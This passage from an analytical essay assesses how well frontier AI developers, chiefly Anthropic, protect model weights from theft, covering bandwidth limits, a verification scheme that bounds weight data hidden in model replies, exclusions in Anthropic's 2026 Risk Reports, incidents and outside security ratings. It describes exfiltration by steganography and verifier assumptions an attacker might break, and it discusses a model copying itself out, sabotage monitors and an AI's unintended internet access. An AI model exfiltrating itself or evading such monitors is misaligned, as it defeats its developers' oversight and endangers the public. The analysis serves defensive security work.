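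The standard would put the weights in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times in the protected areas, and hardware would limit how much data could leave each enclave.

The passage on this limit comes closest to a security argument. Thiergart and colleagues claim that a physical limit prevents theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected". They state the assumption behind this claim, that the models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and say that the developer needs other controls if it is false. But the claim also depends on the value of the limit, which they leave open. At 1 megabit per second, an undetected thief could copy out the 1-terabyte model, once compressed, in just over three weeks. Under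 the standard, staff also move larger amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, which the limit does not cover.

The draft gives reasons for many individual controls but does not argue that together they would defeat the attacker it describes. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, written as additions to a US government catalogue of security controls. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 needs many other measures. This version has none specifically against a model that tries to copy itself out, though they expect many of the defences against state attackers to help.

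They are candid about what they don't know. Their open questions include:

- whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help
- whether encrypted links between sites can withstand attacks by states
- how low the bandwidth limit should be
- whether AI chips with the necessary security features will be available in time
- whether certification by a company's own security chief provides meaningful assurance.

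In a security case, each of these would be an undeveloped branch. The question about chips affects the physical route because the makers of current commercial chips exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

### A measured bound on the model's replies

A public service that cannot accept a tight bandwidth limit can instead check what its replies contain. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls the server running the model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies.

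Their defence relies on replies being largely reproducible. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and picks each one partly at random. The random choices come from a starting number called a seed, so someone with the same model, prompt and seed can nearly always work out which token should come next. The check has three stages:

1. A gateway records every prompt, reply and seed.
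2. A separate verification server takes a random sample of these records and recomputes the probabilities at each position in the reply.
3. It flags tokens that an honest server would have been very unlikely to produce.

Tiny rounding differences between runs sometimes make more than one token plausible. To avoid a flag, the attacker must choose among the plausible tokens. If the verifier would accept *k* tokens at some position, the choice there can convey at most log₂ *k* bits, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. The limit for a whole reply is the sum of the limits at each position.

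Rinberg and colleagues measured how much hidden information an attacker could send in a model's replies without being detected. They tested four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, the attacker could use less than 0.5% of the replies' capacity to carry hidden information, which would slow theft of the weights by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte of text a day would then take over 200 days instead of about one.

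The verifier doesn't have to check every message. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one that does.

This is much better evidence than a statement that the developer monitors its traffic, but it leaves some doubts. The test prompts were ordinary, while an attacker could look for prompts that leave more tokens plausible. Rinberg and colleagues don't know how much this would help the attacker. They also give the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. With 500-token replies, the first rate would produce, on average, five false alarms per reply and the second one every 20 replies, a large difference for the staff who had to investigate them.

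The bound also depends on several assumptions:

- The verification server is honest and does not leak the weights itself.
- The logs are complete, and nobody has altered them.
- The attacker cannot predict which replies the server will check.
- No information escapes by other means, such as the timing of replies.
- The attacker cannot influence the seeds.

The paper is inconsistent about the last assumption, since its main threat model lets an outside accomplice choose the seeds but its appendix rules this out. In a security case, the assumptions would become claims that need support from other branches of the argument. For example, the integrity of the logs depends on network security and on the people who administer them.

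If all of this held, the check could be combined with a bandwidth limit. At 1 megabit per second, a 200-fold slowdown would increase the time needed to steal the weights from 23 days to more than 12 years, provided that the link carried only replies subject to the check. Rinberg and colleagues stress that their scheme detects hidden messages rather than preventing theft, and that it cannot protect weights by itself. Neither the check nor the bandwidth limit would stop an insider from leaving with the weights on a drive.

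## What have AI developers shown so far?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published Risk Reports in February and August 2026, each with an appendix on the theft of model weights. Neither appendix is a complete security case, but they contain some of the parts, including a description of the attackers and a list of defences, so a reader can check what is missing.

The reports are part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company has written for itself. Anthropic gives its stronger models a tier of protection called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These models could give real help to someone trying to cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, if that person had full access to them, as a thief with the weights would.

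### Which thieves the claim covers

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, the stated aim is that ASL-3 weights should be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. The attackers in scope include criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic explicitly leaves out:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, which can build new attacks on software flaws that nobody else knows about
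- "sophisticated insiders", and insiders with persistent access to systems that process the weights.

The strongest part of the appendix makes clear that the report is not evidence that a foreign intelligence service would fail to steal Claude.

Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders covers more people than the term suggests. A footnote defines them as those who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or "can request time-limited access" to them. The definition doesn't depend on skill, so an employee of no particular ability who is allowed to request access is out of scope. The claim covers only staff who have no persistent access and can't request temporary access. RAND's SL3 requires a developer to be likely to stop insiders such as disgruntled employees, so by its own description Anthropic does not claim to meet SL3 in full.

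Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the industry. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), its policy recommends that, for AI that automates research, weight theft should not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe "even if malicious insiders have high levels of access".

The rest of the claim is hard to test because Anthropic gives no probability for "highly protected" and no period over which the protection should last. "Most attackers" is also weak, because attackers are not equally dangerous. A developer could stop 99 of 100 groups and still lose its weights to the other one.

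The system's boundary is also unclear. Customers can use Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model covered in February, through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those companies' machines presumably hold copies of the weights. Anthropic lists the compromise of cloud infrastructure among the attacks it has analysed, but the appendix does not make clear whether an engineer at one of those companies counts as an insider.

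### Ten controls and no test results

The support for the claim is a list of ten "notable security controls". Sorting them by the five routes from the illustrative case gives an uneven result:

| Route | Controls on Anthropic's list |
|---|---|
| Network | Limits on outgoing bandwidth; only approved software on staff devices; hardware keys for logging in; only approved devices; limits on where cloud systems may store weights; hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts; separation of networks; central monitoring; rejection of sensitive requests from unapproved locations |
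| Insiders | A second employee must approve requests for access to weights |
| Physical access | None specifically |
| Supply chain | None specifically, though the rule on approved software would block some malicious code |
| Model outputs | None specifically |

Several of the network controls would also hinder an insider, and Anthropic may well have other controls that it did not consider notable. Its threat analysis lists physical and supply chain attacks among its six categories, but the appendix contains almost no information for judging these two routes, which account for 14 of RAND's 38 attack vectors.

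Anthropic's account of its security programme doesn't include any results. Anthropic writes that it has "attempted to broadly align" the programme with established security standards and that the programme "attempts to implement" several layers of defence. These statements describe effort, but a reviewer would want to know whether hired attackers tried to copy the weights, how long they had, and how far they got.

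Anthropic does publish this sort of evidence on other subjects. The same report describes an AI monitor that looks for sabotage in the coding work Claude does inside the company. In tests on staged attacks, the monitor caught 91% of 187 attempts in one set, 98% of 46 in another and all 37 in a third. Anthropic also admits that human review of Claude's commands seems weak against even simple disguises. The report mentions automatic tests that check that two machines forbidden to exchange traffic can't do so. Those tests would be decent evidence that networks are separated, but Anthropic doesn't use them in the weights appendix. A security case is supposed to make it easy to trace a claim to its support, but the monitoring section's cross-reference to the discussion of weights points to Appendix 7.12, and the appendices end at 7.9.

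The bandwidth limit is the control that comes closest to having an argument behind it. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025, it relied on the size of the weights, as in the earlier example, and added that unusual traffic could trigger a block. It expected limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief could hardly finish before being noticed, even after breaking into much of the system, so it did not think they were low enough yet. The February report claims only that the limits make theft "more time-consuming and detectable", and it gives no rate. A thief would need about 4.4 hours to send out a 2-terabyte model at 1 gigabit per second, and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. Whether either limit would stop the theft depends on how quickly Anthropic's staff react to an alarm, which the report also does not give.

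### The August report

By August 2026, Anthropic's models had improved a great deal. Mowshowitz describes the step from Opus 4.6 to its successor, Mythos Preview, as equal to several ordinary releases, and Anthropic's August risk report revealed a still stronger system, "Model 2", for internal use only. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a security blogger's account of the report, lists the same ten controls and main exclusions as before. Mowshowitz thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad, and he objects that Anthropic still treats state attackers as out of scope.

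Anthropic was franker about the limits this time. It acknowledged that its security does not stretch to sophisticated insiders or to states with new zero-day attacks, and added that no other frontier developer's does either. It also expects the problem to get harder, for reasons that *Reading It For The Cybers* finds plausible:

- New computing capacity comes from several providers, some with less mature security than others, which gives attackers more places to try.
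- AI is improving faster than defences are, and attackers can use it.
- As Anthropic makes it harder to misuse Claude or copy its abilities through ordinary accounts, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

In a security case, these trends would be defeaters, and each would belong beside the claim it threatens. The last is unusual because success in one part of the company's defences could weaken the case for another. Anthropic reports them but does not estimate how long its present protection will last.

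The August report also makes it harder to tell which controls are weak. In February, Anthropic marked a redaction beside the rule that a second employee must approve access. In August, it redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so readers have to treat all ten with suspicion.

Some of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed bear on whether it would notice a theft. In April 2026, contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Mythos Preview, which remained accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had reached the weights. A separate mistake switched off its filters for biological weapons on all traffic from human feedback vendors for eleven months. The same setting switched off the record of what the filters would have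 flagged, which made the mistake harder to detect. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic ran an evaluation in which its AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. None of these incidents was a theft of weights, and the systems that failed were not necessarily the ones that guard them. But "central monitoring" is one of the ten listed controls, and its value depends on the kind of vigilance that was missing in these cases.

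Anthropic discusses the risk of a model copying itself out mainly in its chapter on misaligned AI, separately from its weights appendix. It argues there, in part, that staff would probably detect such an attempt and limit the damage. Mowshowitz is not convinced that the company could reliably stop future models from escaping, and thinks it assumes too quickly that it could contain the harm afterwards. The separation also creates a practical difficulty, because a model working as an agent inside the company may have access that would put a human employee outside the appendix's scope. Anthropic therefore can't simply reuse the assumptions of one argument in the other.

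### Other developers and the law

Google DeepMind has said more about how secure developers should be than about its own security. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND's security level SL2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations would provide context for an assurance case's top claim, but the developer would still have to state that claim and support it. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call safety cases an "aspirational north star", which implies that the company does not think it is producing complete ones yet.

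The law mostly requires developers to describe their security practices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights, but they don't have to argue that those practices are good enough. They may redact details for security reasons, but must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as they safely can. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks.

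The European Union's code of practice comes closer to requiring an argument. A company that signs it must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders, and explain to the EU's AI Office how its measures meet that goal. The public may see only a summary. Anthropic handles legal requirements that go beyond its Risk Reports in separate documents, so the exclusions in those reports don't show what it has told regulators.

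### Outside verdicts

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper attributed the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the story (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this was well below what was needed against a state such as China.

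Anthropic disputed how the story characterised the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That is a serious objection to a precise rating, since outsiders can't count the people who can read the weights or find out whether an alarm works. But it makes little difference to the main conclusion, because Anthropic's stated aim excludes insiders and so already falls below SL3. Neither company replied immediately to Reuters. OpenAI has published no comparable list of exclusions to check its rating against.

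Rosen says in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) that to close the gap, the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and restrict employees' access, all of which could slow model development. She also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and should be required to. Constantin (2026) reported in November, in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, that both companies have been hiring from US intelligence to counter spying by states. These recruits may help a lot, but a security case would still have to show what they had changed.

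An actual break-in also provides some evidence. In July 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Claude to get into OpenAI. They took over two employee accounts, writes Harjas (2026) in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. According to the headline of a Tom's Hardware story that Harjas links to, they also reached the internal codebase and proposed a harmless change as proof. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, writes that the attempt was part of a bug-hunting programme.

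Harjas concludes that a state could easily steal the companies' secrets. That seems reasonable for source code, but it doesn't directly follow for weights, because a thief with an employee's account might still face a second approver, a separate network and a bandwidth limit. OpenAI would need to show that those barriers would have held, and a test that stopped at the codebase can't establish whether they would. The break-in is stronger evidence against any argument that assumes outsiders cannot get hold of a staff account.

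### Why the lack of known thefts proves little

The public incidents just described stopped short of the weights, which fits the International AI Safety Report's finding of no documented theft up to December 2025. How much comfort this gives depends on how likely the public would be to hear of a theft. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights, and a 30% chance that such a theft would have become public by now. Hearing of no theft should lower the estimate only slightly:

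```
Theft, and nobody hears of it:     0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14
No theft, so nothing to hear:      0.80
Chance of theft after no news:     0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.80) ≈ 15%
```

The 20% and 30% figures are invented, but the calculation shows what to examine. The public will learn of a theft only if the developer detects it and somebody discloses it. Anthropic's incidents give reason to doubt that a developer would detect a theft. Disclosure is also uncertain, because SB 53 counts the exfiltration of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and developers report such incidents to the state rather than to the public. A company that discovered a covert theft by a foreign government might also have strong reasons not to disclose it.

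### Secrecy and outside audit

Critics can fairly complain that nobody outside Anthropic can check its claims about weights, though a full account of its defences would, as Anthropic can fairly answer, help thieves. Anthropic says it made its February redactions for public safety. In August it withheld particular weaknesses in its internal monitoring, partly to keep them out of the training data of future models, which might learn from them how to avoid being monitored.

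However, some of the missing details are safe to publish. The exact bandwidth limit might help an attacker plan a slow theft, but it is harder to see how it would help an attacker to learn that an outside team with inside knowledge spent three months trying to extract a dummy file and failed. Anthropic could also say how many people can read the weights, to the nearest hundred, without naming them.

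When details need to stay secret, a developer can give an outside auditor confidential access and let the auditor publish a verdict. Anthropic tried something like this when a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors Claude for misbehaviour. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Readers learned that the test took place and roughly how it went, but not how to repeat it. Less reassuringly, Mowshowitz notes that none of the new vulnerabilities was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

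An equivalent audit for weights would have to cover cloud services, buildings and suppliers as well as software, and the auditor would become another insider with dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the Risk Report, but did not do so for the August edition. Mowshowitz thinks it should request one next time. Such a review would also address Anthropic's objection to the RAND assessments, if the reviewers could see the systems that RAND could not.
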